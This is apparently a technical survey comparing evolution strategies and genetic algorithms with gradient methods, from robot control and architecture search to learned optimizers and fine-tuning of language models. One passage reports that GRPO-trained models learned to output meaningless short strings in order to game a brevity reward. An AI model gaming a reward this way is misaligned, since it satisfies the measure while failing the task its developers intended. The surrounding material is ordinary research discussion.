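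| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 0.53 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | 1.1 |

With so few weights, a search in weight space has few parameters to estimate, while a policy gradient still has to separate the effects of noise in thousands of actions. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020), a reply to this work, describes a case in which noise in the actions amounts to searching 6,000 dimensions and noise in the weights only 17. The humanoid's linear policy has the most weights, about 6,400, and weight-space search has no advantage on that task.

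ARS also needed far fewer environment steps than OpenAI-ES. To match the same TRPO results, ARS needed 0.4 times as many steps as TRPO on Hopper and 1.7 times as many on Walker2d, while OpenAI-ES needed about 7 and 8 times as many. Part of this improvement came from a change to the reward. During training, Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus for staying upright, because with the bonus ARS too found policies that stood still. They also compared ARS with the off-policy method SAC on four tasks, and SAC did better on two. After 10 million steps, SAC scored about 11,500 on HalfCheetah and ARS scored 5,024, and on Ant SAC scored about 2,500 and ARS scored 2,072.

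Mania and colleagues use their own results to criticize the usual measure of sample efficiency, which counts the steps in the final run but not in the runs used to choose its settings. When they let ARS ignore poor directions, which adds one more setting to tune, the episodes it needed on Walker2d fell from 89,600 to 24,000. They ask whether a fair count should include every tuning run. With settings tuned on three random seeds, ARS succeeded on about 70% of 100 new seeds for most tasks, but on only 20% for Walker2d. A comparison with three seeds per method can easily miss a failure rate that high.

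The ARS experiments also included a classical control problem whose best possible controller is known. Estimating the system's equations from data and solving for the controller took orders of magnitude fewer samples than ARS. So an R near 1 between two methods that learn no model of their environment doesn't mean that either is close to efficient.

### Keeping mutations that help

A GA never computes a gradient, but its smallest version, a single network with no population, still follows one. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case. At each step, the algorithm adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and keeps the result if the loss has not increased.

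If σ is tiny, the slope along a mutation determines the change in loss, so the algorithm accepts the half of mutations that point downhill. Averaged over all proposals, with rejected ones counted as no movement, the weights move σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, downhill along the gradient. Accepted mutations average to zero in every other direction, so the average movement is straight down the gradient, with the same length however steep the slope is. The algorithm also adds random noise with a variance of σ²/2 per weight. A softer rule that sometimes accepts a worse network gives ordinary gradient descent plus noise.

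Whitelam and colleagues checked this on networks with 90 and 7,489 weights that learned to reproduce a sine wave. Averaged over 1,000 independent runs for the small network and 100 for the large one, the weights followed nearly the same paths as under gradient descent.

The correspondence matches the paths of the two methods after time is rescaled, so it doesn't determine how many evaluations neuroevolution needs. Each mutation moves the weights by a fixed fraction of σ on average, so halving σ doubles the number of mutations needed to cover the same distance. As σ shrinks, the match with gradient descent improves, but the number of evaluations grows without limit. In the test on the small network, each neuroevolution run took about ten million mutations and gradient descent took a million steps. This tenfold difference is a poor measure of relative sample efficiency, because Whitelam and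 colleagues chose a very low learning rate for gradient descent and got the same results with a rate ten times higher.

The formulas imply that each proposal moves the weights by 0.4σ along the gradient on average, and by about σ√(d/2) in random directions, where d is the number of weights. If all directions are equally curved, a proposal with the best σ makes on average about 1/(πd) as much progress as an exact gradient step. Matching one such step therefore takes roughly three evaluations per weight, or about 23,500 for the larger network.

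*Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant* (2022) reports that the method trains networks of about a hundred and about a million weights similarly well, because the share of accepted mutations need not fall sharply as networks grow. But a search can accept half its mutations even when each one barely improves the network. The method worked less well on networks whose parts were very different from each other, and adapting the mutations to the network made it much more efficient.

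### What the losers' scores are worth

The same calculation applies to the GA of Such and colleagues. Mutations change the score by normally distributed amounts, and the top 20 of 1,000 average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. A surviving mutation therefore extends about 2.4σ along the gradient and σ√d perpendicular to it, so the squared cosine of its angle to the gradient is about 5.9/d. With 1,000 evaluations per generation, the GA needs about 170 evaluations per weight to match one exact gradient step.

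| Search method | Evaluations per weight to match one exact step |
|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES, mirrored pairs | 2 |
| One network, keep the mutation if the loss does not rise | about 3 |
| Average of the best 50 of 798 | 4 to 6 |
| GA, 20 separate parents from 1,000 | about 170 |

These figures assume equal curvature in all directions, scores without noise, and a population much smaller than the number of weights. Under those conditions, a larger population helps a GA little. The best of 1,000 mutations lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a million about 4.9. Progress grows with the square of that distance, so a thousand times as many evaluations gives only 2.3 times the progress. An evolution strategy's progress would grow nearly in proportion to the number of evaluations.

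The simulated humanoid task, which uses a network with roughly 167,000 weights, tests this. The GA passed a score of 6,000 after about 1,500 generations, and OpenAI-ES after about 100. Since each GA generation tested 12,500 networks for five episodes each, the GA used roughly 90 times as many episodes. (The ratio is about 60 by Lehman and colleagues' figures.) The formula correctly predicts that the GA needs more episodes, but its predicted ratio of about 7,000 is far too high. The likely reason is that only a small share of the humanoid's weight directions matter, as with the digit images.

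Keeping the best network also has an advantage over averaging across many, as OpenAI-ES does. Such and colleagues built a maze in which a robot earns more the closer it gets to the goal in a straight line, so the reward leads it into dead ends. In 8 of 10 runs, OpenAI-ES got stuck early, near a narrow corridor. A few of its copies may have made it through, but if most crashed into the walls, the average score in that direction was lower. The GA needs only one network to get through, and it passed the corridor but got stuck in the next dead end. It reached the goal when the reward was replaced with novelty, the distance between a robot's final position and those of earlier robots. DQN and a policy gradient method also failed to reach the goal, but they were tested without any of the exploration bonuses that researchers have developed for them.

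### Averaging the winners, and crossover

The third row of the table describes a textbook evolution strategy from the 1970s, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested on eight Atari games with networks of 1.7 million weights. It makes 798 noisy copies of one network, keeps the best 50, and replaces the original with their weighted average. According to the formula, it should need two to three times as many evaluations as OpenAI-ES, compared with 85 times as many for the GA.

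In Chrabaszcz and colleagues' experiment, the textbook evolution strategy and OpenAI-ES performed about equally well. After the longer training time, the textbook version was significantly better in 9 of 24 paired runs and worse in 7. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because each test compared 30 games played by one trained network with 30 played by another, and runs of the same algorithm varied widely. On Q*bert, the three textbook runs ended at 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The network from the first run had found a bug in the game, but it still scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' own version of OpenAI-ES scored at least 1,250 on Q*bert after an hour, whereas Salimans and colleagues had reported 148.

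Averaging helps because the selected offspring all share the useful part of their mutations, while the random parts differ and largely cancel. Hans-Georg Beyer, who worked out the theory for evolution strategies in the 1990s, called this genetic repair. By the same formula, averaging the GA's 20 parents before mutating them would cut its evaluations per weight from 170 to about 9.

Crossover usually swaps weights between parents instead of averaging them. Each of the child's weights carries one parent's full random change, so these changes do not cancel within a single generation. Crossover's benefit must come from combining improvements that arose in different lineages, as recombination does in living populations.

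Crossover is difficult for neural networks because the neurons in a hidden layer can appear in any order without changing what the network computes. Two networks that play an Atari game well might both have a neuron that tracks the ball and one that tracks the paddle, but in swapped positions. A child that takes the first neuron from one parent and the second from the other could then have two ball trackers and no paddle tracker. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) addresses this by pairing the neurons of the two parents that respond most similarly before combining the weights. NEAT avoids the problem by numbering every new connection when it first appears, so that crossover can line up the parts that two networks inherited from the same ancestor.

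The NEAT paper is also one of the few to measure crossover's contribution separately. On the task of balancing two poles on a moving cart, NEAT needed about 3,600 evaluations with crossover and about 5,600 without it. This reduction is useful, but removing NEAT's other main features hurt performance much more, and the networks had only a handful of connections.

In a large GA like that of Such and colleagues, misaligned neurons may be less of a problem for crossover than they seem. With only 20 parents per generation, chance alone would leave the whole population descended from a single network after about 40 generations, and selection would speed this up. Networks this closely related mostly still have their neurons in the same order, but they also differ in fewer ways, so crossover has less to combine.

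## Evolution as the outer loop around learning

The searches described so far set a network's weights directly, and the network is finished when the search ends. Natural selection instead selects genomes, which guide the growth of brains that keep changing their connections as the animal learns. The human genome could hardly specify each synapse, because its three billion base pairs hold about 750 megabytes and a human brain has something like 10¹⁴ synapses. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* describes genes as setting coarse attributes of a nervous system, which experience then refines, since the environment contains more information than the genes can hold.

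Machine learning has the same arrangement when an outer loop of evolution searches over the starting conditions for an inner loop of training, such as the architecture, the learning rule or the initial weights. If λ stands for these starting conditions and θ*(λ) for the weights that training produces from them, the outer loop looks for the λ with the lowest loss L(θ*(λ)). In the evolution anchor, nearly all the neural computation takes place in the inner loop, during the animals' lives.

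The efficiency ratios in the thousands on digit images come from using evolution in the inner loop, where it competes with backpropagation to train a network's weights. If brains learn by some means other than evolution, those ratios are weak evidence about natural selection. It may be fairer to compare methods on the outer loop, where gradients are hard to compute because the number of layers is a whole number, two neurons either connect or don't, and a learning rule affects the final loss only through thousands of training steps. Other search methods therefore usually get the same information as evolution, one score per training run.

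### Searching for architectures

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, compared evolution with reinforcement learning and random search on equal terms, using each to design networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Each network was a stack of two kinds of repeated block, and the search designed both. A block has five steps, and each step takes two earlier results, applies an operation such as a convolution or pooling to each, and adds the outputs.

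The evolutionary method started with a population of 100 random architectures. In each cycle it drew 25 at random from the population, copied the most accurate, and changed one connection or one operation in the copy. It then trained the new network for 25 passes through the images and added it to the population. The reinforcement learning method trained a controller network to generate architectures, using their accuracy as its reward. Random search drew every architecture independently. Each method had five runs of 20,000 architectures, and each run took about seven days on 450 GPUs.

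Evolution reached half its maximum accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning needed, but by the end the two were about equally accurate. R, counted in fitness evaluations, was therefore about 0.5 early on and about 1 at the end. Real and colleagues did not give a more exact figure for the speed difference because it depends on the accuracy level chosen. The evolved networks also needed fewer FLOP to classify an image. The best of them, AmoebaNet-A, had a test error of 3.34% with 3.2 million weights, against 3.41% with 3.3 million for the best network from the original reinforcement learning study.

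Each evaluation here took almost four GPU-hours on average and showed the network about 1.1 million images to produce one score. That score is noisy, since the same architecture can train well or badly by luck. Real and colleagues dealt with this by removing the oldest network in each cycle instead of the worst in a sample, which is the usual method. This prevents a lucky network from remaining a parent for the whole run, and an architecture survives only if its copies keep training well. This explanation was a conjecture, but removing the oldest network did better in an artificial search problem where noise was the only difficulty.

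Both methods beat random search only slightly. In the study that introduced this set of blocks, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), the best network from reinforcement learning was just over 1% more accurate than the best from random search at equal computation. Human experts had chosen the building blocks, so even a randomly drawn network was decent, which left little room for a more efficient search method to do better.

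Architecture search soon took much less computation. In DARTS, a method that Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang published in 2018, one large network contains all the candidate operations, each with a mixing weight. Backpropagation trains the mixing weights along with the ordinary ones, and at the end the search keeps the operations with the largest mixing weights. A search took at most about four GPU-days, compared with 3,150 for one evolutionary run, and found networks at least as accurate on CIFAR-10. That makes R about 800 in GPU-days, although the GPUs were of different generations.

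Most of this saving probably comes from training the candidates together rather than from the gradient. The evolutionary search had trained each candidate from scratch. Random search can also share weights between candidates, and in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that it then did about as well as the more elaborate methods. Natural selection doesn't have this saving, because a newborn animal doesn't inherit what animals with other genomes have learned, apart from what they teach it.

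### Growing networks and compact genomes

NEAT, which evolves structure and weights together, starts with networks that have no hidden neurons and adds neurons and connections by mutation. It has no inner loop, since its networks do not learn during their trials. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen tested it on a harder version of the two-pole balancing task, in which the network receives no velocity information. NEAT needed about 33,000 fitness evaluations, compared with about 169,000 for the best method with a fixed structure. Starting small seems to explain much of the difference, because the search has fewer weights to optimize. In the easier version of the task, NEAT without growth needed about eight times as many evaluations and failed in 80% of runs. Later comparisons have favored growing networks in some cases and fixed networks in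 others.

HyperNEAT, from Stanley, David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci (2009), separates the genome from the network it describes. Every neuron gets a position on a grid. The genome is a small network that takes the coordinates of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them:

w = f(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

Running f once for every pair of neurons sets every connection in the network. The same genome can describe the 14,641 possible connections between two layers of 11 × 11 neurons or the roughly 9.2 million between two layers of 55 × 55. In a task that required finding the larger of two squares, networks that HyperNEAT had evolved on a small grid still worked on a much finer one without further evolution.

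The search now has only as many dimensions as the genome has numbers, perhaps a few dozen, regardless of how many weights the network has, so the dimension penalty from the theory of evolution strategies shrinks. But the search can no longer control individual weights, because changing one number in f changes the whole pattern. Jeff Clune and colleagues found in 2011 that HyperNEAT's advantage over evolving each weight separately shrank as the problem became less regular. Adding a second stage of evolution that adjusted individual weights helped. In an animal, learning could make such corrections.

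### Evolving the learning algorithm

An architecture search keeps the learning rule fixed. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved the rule as well, starting from empty programs. Each program had three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from each labelled example. Mutations inserted, removed or altered instructions, which were drawn from 65 operations of roughly high-school mathematics, with no derivatives and nothing specific to machine learning. A program's fitness was its performance on new examples after its learning part had run on the training examples.

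Good programs are very rare in this space. On the task of fitting a linear relation, about one random program in 10⁷ matched a hand-written solution, and evolution found such programs about five times as efficiently as random search. The gap widened on harder tasks, and random search found no solutions when the data came from a small neural network with one hidden layer. Evolution can build on partial solutions, since a program with one useful instruction already scores better than an empty one.

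In AutoML-Zero, whether learning evolved depended on how much the tasks varied. When fitness was measured on a single task, evolution hard-coded the right weights into the program. When it was measured on 100 tasks that each needed different weights, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network trained by backpropagation. This suggests that biological evolution builds in what stays the same across lives and leaves the rest to learning, though AutoML-Zero is a very simple model of it.

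In a larger experiment on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the best evolved program reached 84.06% accuracy on unseen images. A hand-designed two-layer network, a textbook method from the 1980s, reached 82.22% after Real and colleagues tuned it with as much computation as the evolutionary search used. The search ran for five days on 10,000 processes, each testing 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so it tested around 10¹³ programs in total. It reached this speed partly by recognising programs that did the same thing and reusing their scores. No gradient method has searched the same space, so R cannot be calculated.

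Real and colleagues also started evolution from a working network and varied the conditions under which it learned, with 30 runs per condition and 30 controls.

| Condition | What evolved | Runs | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples, against 800 | Random noise added inside the network | 8 | 0 |
| 10 passes through the data, against 100 | A learning rate that falls over time | 30 | 3 |
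| All ten classes, against two | A learning rate computed from the weights | 24 | 0 |

The first two are standard remedies that human researchers had found for the same problems. Real and colleagues could not explain the third.

Nearly all of AutoML-Zero's mutations are useless because they are random edits to code. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) use a language model to propose the edits. Each system keeps a collection of programs, prompts the model to improve on some that scored well, and scores the result automatically. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method previously known for that case, which dated from 1969, used 49. Google DeepMind reported that FunSearch used millions of samples from its language model, while thousands were enough for AlphaEvolve.

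These counts are much lower than 10¹³, but the tasks are too different for a ratio to be meaningful. Gradient descent on a great deal of human code has also taught the language model which edits tend to make sense. A count of fitness evaluations leaves out this training, while a FLOP count would have to include some share of it.

### Optimizers trained by evolution strategies

In a learned optimizer, backpropagation computes the gradient at each training step, and a small neural network converts it into a weight update. The outer loop trains this small network. Because the network's weights are continuous and every operation in the inner loop is differentiable, backpropagation through the entire training run could also compute the exact gradient for the outer loop.

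*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains why backpropagating through training often fails. The derivative of the final loss contains a product with one factor for every training step, each describing how a small change in the weights at that step carries over to the next. If a typical factor is 1.01, the product over 2,000 steps is about 440 million. The gradient is then correct but useless, because the loss surface is so jagged that its slope at one point does not predict the loss nearby.

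Metz and colleagues showed this with a learned optimizer that trained small networks on handwritten digits. The outer loss was a smooth function of the optimizer's weights for short runs, but became jagged in some regions for long ones. Averaging the loss over small random changes to those weights made it smooth again. An evolution strategy follows the slope of this average, and because it uses only loss values, its estimate of the slope stays bounded however steep the original surface is. Backpropagation can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the run to estimate the same slope. For a long enough inner loop, then, R falls below 1 even against an exact gradient. Metz and colleagues note that the evolution strategy is still at a disadvantage when the optimizer has many weights.

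The largest attempt of this kind is VeLO. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), training every network in the inner loop to completion for each estimate. They reported that VeLO trained faster than Adam on all 83 of their test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half, when only Adam's learning rate was tuned. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) then tested it on four larger standard tasks against five ordinary optimizers at their default settings. VeLO did not consistently reach a lower loss, and it was not faster. It also needed tuning, because the user has to state the number of training steps in advance and the results depended heavily on that number.

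Later work got better results from much less computation. *Celo* (2025) used 24 GPU-hours for the outer loop, and *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) used 4.5. Celo2's inner tasks were four sets of images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, yet the optimizer remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than any model it was trained on, and outperformed VeLO there. VeLO used 4,000 TPU-months, about 650,000 times as much as Celo2 if the difference between the chips is ignored.

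Part of this saving comes from persistent evolution strategies, a method from *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021). VeLO's outer loop got information only at the end of each inner run. The persistent version updates the optimizer every 50 inner steps, so a run of 2,000 steps gives 40 updates, and it corrects for the bias that such short segments would otherwise cause. Selection on animals is closer to VeLO in this respect, because it gets most of its information from one number per life. Moudgil and colleagues also made the outer loop's task easier by fixing the size of each update, leaving the learning rate for the user to tune, and adding a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer. Human design has probably saved more here than any improvement in evolution strategies. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*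 (2026), training each of five such optimizers took between 3 and 6.5 hours on one GPU.

### The Baldwin effect

Animals do not genetically pass on what they learn, but learning can still change which genes spread. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed it in a simulation where evolution without learning has almost no chance of finding the solution.

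Each organism has 20 genes, and each gene sets one connection in its brain. Only one combination of the 20 settings is useful. If every gene is fixed as right or wrong, a random organism has that combination with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. Selection cannot build up the combination gradually, because an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none. Even if the right organism appeared, mating with an ordinary partner would break up its combination in the next generation.

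Hinton and Nowlan gave the genes a third form, which leaves the connection open for learning to set. At the start each gene was correct with probability 1/4, wrong with probability 1/4 and open with probability 1/2. The population had 1,000 organisms. During its life, each one tried random settings of its open connections up to 1,000 times and stopped if it hit the right combination. Its fitness, which determined its expected number of offspring, was

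1 + 19n/1000

where n is the number of trials left when it stopped. An organism that never succeeds has fitness 1, and one born with all 20 connections correct has fitness 20.

With learning, fitness rises gradually toward the correct combination. An organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones has to guess among only 1,024 combinations, and has a 62% chance of success within its life. With more correct genes, it succeeds sooner and leaves more offspring. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as learning giving value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless. In the simulation, wrong genes disappeared within a few dozen generations and correct ones spread. The pressure to fix the remaining open genes then weakened, because an organism with four open genes needs only about 16 guesses, which gives it a fitness of 19.7 out of a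 maximum of 20.

Learning reduces the number of lifetimes the search needs, but not the number of guesses. With the starting probabilities above, about one organism in 1,800 finds the combination during its life, which is almost 600 times better than one in a million. A first generation of 1,000 therefore has a roughly 40% chance of containing an organism that finds it. But each organism can make 1,000 guesses, and per guess the learners do slightly worse than blind search over all 2²⁰ combinations, because many of them carry a wrong gene and can never succeed. Learning moved the search from the outer loop to the inner one, where a trial takes a moment instead of a lifetime. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms only guess at random and don't really learn. A learner that could tell which connections were helping would save guesses too.

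Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested the effect with real learning. They evolved the starting weights of small networks with a genetic algorithm, but scored each network only after a short period of gradient descent. Offspring inherited their parent's weights from before that training, plus noise. Selection therefore favoured networks that learned the task well, whether or not they could already do it.

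Before any learning, the evolved networks balanced a pole for 5.3 steps on average, no better than the 6.9 steps of untrained networks. Gradient descent and an ordinary genetic algorithm both reached the maximum of 1,000. The evolved networks did match the successful networks' left-or-right actions more often than chance, so they had encoded some information about the task.

The second task was to learn facts such as that a canary can fly. Again, the networks' loss at birth stayed flat or rose over 4,000 generations, but the training they needed to learn the task fell from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. Each generation gave every network 100 passes of training, so with 100 networks, the population size in the ordinary genetic algorithm, evolution used 40 million passes to save about 1,450 per network. Evolution would reduce the total amount of training only after some 28,000 networks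 had learned the task. That is far more networks than an engineer would usually train, though a small number of learners for most animal species.

The test used the same facts that the networks had evolved on, so the starting weights may have stored part of the answer in a form that shows up only after some training. Testing on new facts would show whether evolution had made the networks better learners in general. Midler and Pan Vazquez also did not compare evolution with a gradient method for finding good starting weights, such as MAML (Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine, 2017), which backpropagates through a few steps of the inner loop. Their genome had one entry for every weight, so it did not compress the network into a much smaller description, as HyperNEAT and real genomes do.

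## Evolution strategies on large language models

In the worst case, an evolution strategy needs about one random direction per weight to match one exact gradient step. For a language model with four billion weights, that means running the model eight billion times per step, because each direction is both added to and subtracted from the weights. In 2025, researchers began to improve models of this size using 30 copies per step, each with random noise added to its weights. On one task, their models did much better than models trained by reinforcement learning with the same number of trials.

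Researchers have used evolution strategies to fine-tune large language models, which means adjusting models that already work. Gradient descent first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it further for a narrower goal, such as solving arithmetic puzzles. Often a program can check the final answer, but nobody has written out the correct reasoning for the model to copy. The task is then a reinforcement learning problem in which each response is an episode that earns a single reward at the end. The usual methods are PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO is a policy gradient method that samples several responses to the same prompt, compares each reward with the group's average, and makes the tokens of the better responses more probable.

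MeZO, which Sadhika Malladi and colleagues published in 2023, had already fine-tuned language models without backpropagation. It is effectively an evolution strategy with a single mirrored pair per step. Its main advantage is that it saves memory, because it does not store the intermediate results from every layer that backpropagation needs. Sarkar and colleagues list MeZO among the methods reported to do about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on supervised tasks, while Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, rate it no better than its baselines. With four billion weights, the cosine between one random direction and the gradient is about 1/63,000, so even a modest result suggested that the worst case does not describe fine-tuning.

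### Thirty noisy copies

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each. Their algorithm is a simplified OpenAI-ES without mirrored pairs, ranks or the Adam optimizer. Each step makes 30 noisy copies of the model with σ = 0.001 and standardizes their scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Each copy always outputs its most probable next token, so all differences between copies come from the noise in the weights. To save memory, the program adds the noise to one layer at a time and later regenerates it from its random seed to subtract it.

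The main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 puzzles and tested on 2,000 others. They gave every method the same total number of responses, or 3 million if each of the 30 copies answered all 200 puzzles in each of the 500 steps. For PPO and GRPO they chose the best of four settings separately for each model, while ES used the same settings throughout. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved. For GRPO, it gives the better result from two group sizes.

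| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

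ES did best on all seven models. Qiu and colleagues also report that in most cases it matched reinforcement learning with less than 20% of the responses, which would put R below 0.2 when measured in responses.

On a second task, Qiu and colleagues rewarded the 7-billion-weight Qwen model for short answers. GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, and stopped only when given a large enough penalty for drifting from the original model. ES never did this and needed no penalty. The standard deviation of its reward between runs was 0.004 to 0.008, compared with roughly 0.04 to 0.06 for GRPO. They suggest that a nonsense solution rarely has neighbours that also score well, so a method that optimizes the average over a neighbourhood tends to avoid it. This task had only two training prompts and eight test prompts, so it is weak evidence about reward hacking in general.

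### Responses needed at equal accuracy

An independent comparison gives a very different ratio. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with four billion weights on four tasks, again with 30 copies and 200 training prompts. They ran ES for 100 or 300 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Before | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
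|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

ES matched or beat GRPO, but it used 600,000 responses in 100 steps and 1.8 million in 300 steps, while GRPO used about 40,000. Measured in responses, R is therefore about 15 for the shorter runs and 45 for the longer ones. Measured in FLOP, R is 3.7 and 11, because ES only has to generate each response, while GRPO needs about four times as much computation per response.

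The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both trained the Llama model with 3 billion weights on Countdown:

| Study | Method | Responses | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoy and colleagues | GRPO | about 40,000 | 37.8% |
| Hoy and colleagues | ES | 600,000 | 37.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | GRPO | 3 million | 39.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | ES | 3 million | 51.6% |

GRPO apparently made most of its progress early and then levelled off, while ES improved more slowly but reached a higher score. ES roughly matched GRPO's final score after 600,000 responses. That is 20% of the responses that Qiu and colleagues gave GRPO, but about 15 times as many as GRPO seems to have needed, so R is around 15 at a target of 38%. Only ES reached 50%. This reading depends on a single Llama run reported by Hoy and colleagues, and on GRPO settings that differed between the studies. GRPO might not have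 levelled off with better settings or more than 200 training prompts.

Small differences in accuracy mean little here. The same untrained Qwen3 model solved an average of 20.8% of the Countdown puzzles in the ES runs and 17.2% in the GRPO runs. GRPO's accuracy also varied more between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points over three Countdown runs, against 0.7 for ES.

ES and GRPO reach equal accuracy only on the task being trained. When Hoy and colleagues trained one model on all four tasks in turn, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. ES did better on an instruction-following test, gaining 2.2 points while GRPO lost 1.3. The Llama model solved 37.4% of the Countdown puzzles right after ES had trained it on them, but only 20.3% after three more tasks. Under GRPO, its score rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. Hoy and colleagues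 also cite Immanuel Abdi and colleagues (2026), who found substantial forgetting under ES in smaller models.

### EGGROLL and the cost of a copy

In Qiu and colleagues' method, each copy has its own weights. GPUs are fast when they can reuse numbers they have already loaded, but here they have to load or generate billions of new numbers for each copy. Giving each copy hundreds of prompts spreads this overhead, but it leaves few copies per step. EGGROLL, by Sarkar and colleagues, removes most of the overhead by giving the noise a simple structure.

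A language model consists mostly of large matrices. Each layer multiplies its input x, a list of n numbers, by a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns. In the simplest version of EGGROLL, a copy handles such a layer as follows:

1. It draws two lists of random numbers, a with m entries and b with n entries. The noise for the weight in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ.
2. It computes Wx with the original weights, which all the copies share.
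3. It multiplies b by x entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a single number, b·x.
4. It multiplies the list a by that number and by σ, and adds this to Wx.

The result is exactly what the noisy matrix would have produced, because

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b·x)

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, ordinary noise takes 16.8 million random numbers per copy, while EGGROLL's noise, a product abᵀ of two vectors, takes 8,192. The GPU can load W once and apply it to the inputs of thousands of copies together. EGGROLL then adds the score-weighted average of the noise to W, as in OpenAI-ES. Each abᵀ has rank one, but a sum of N such matrices can have a rank of up to N, so the update can have a much higher rank than any single copy's noise. EGGROLL can also add up r such products per copy, scaled by 1/√r.

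Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL reaches up to 91% of the speed of running the model on a large batch, and trains about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES at large population sizes. Every response can come from a different perturbed copy of the model. They used it to fine-tune RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models whose fixed-size summary of the text so far allows very large batches. They describe the results on reasoning tasks as competitive with GRPO.

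Rank-one noise lets a single copy try only a tiny subset of the possible changes to a matrix. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that this adds little error when the matrix is large, assuming the score changes linearly with the weights. With ordinary noise on an m by n matrix, the squared error of a gradient estimate from one mirrored pair is mn + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. Noise of rank r raises that multiplier by 2(m + n + 1)/r. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and rank-one noise, the multiplier rises by 16,386 from 16.8 million, or 0.098%. For a 16 by 16 block, the formula gives an increase of 25.7%, and Kaya and Hashemi measured 26.4% on such a block in a real language model.

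They found a different, theoretical problem: the average EGGROLL update need not be the gradient of any objective. They constructed an example in which the update moves away from an optimum, even though the smoothed score also peaks there. The discrepancy vanishes for quadratic scores and otherwise shrinks with σ²/r, where σ is the size of the noise and r is its rank. In practice the discrepancy did not seem to matter, as rank eight scored no better than rank one and took 12–25% longer per step. The size of the noise mattered much more, as raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70–100% on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights.

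#### One evaluation per direction

EGGROLL uses mirrored pairs, which take two evaluations per direction. Kaya and Hashemi's LOO-ROLL instead subtracts the average score of the other copies from each copy's score, so each direction needs only one evaluation. This differs only by a constant factor from subtracting the average score of all copies, as Qiu and colleagues had already done. LOO-ROLL can test twice as many directions with the same number of evaluations, which cut the squared error of the gradient estimate by 49–50%.

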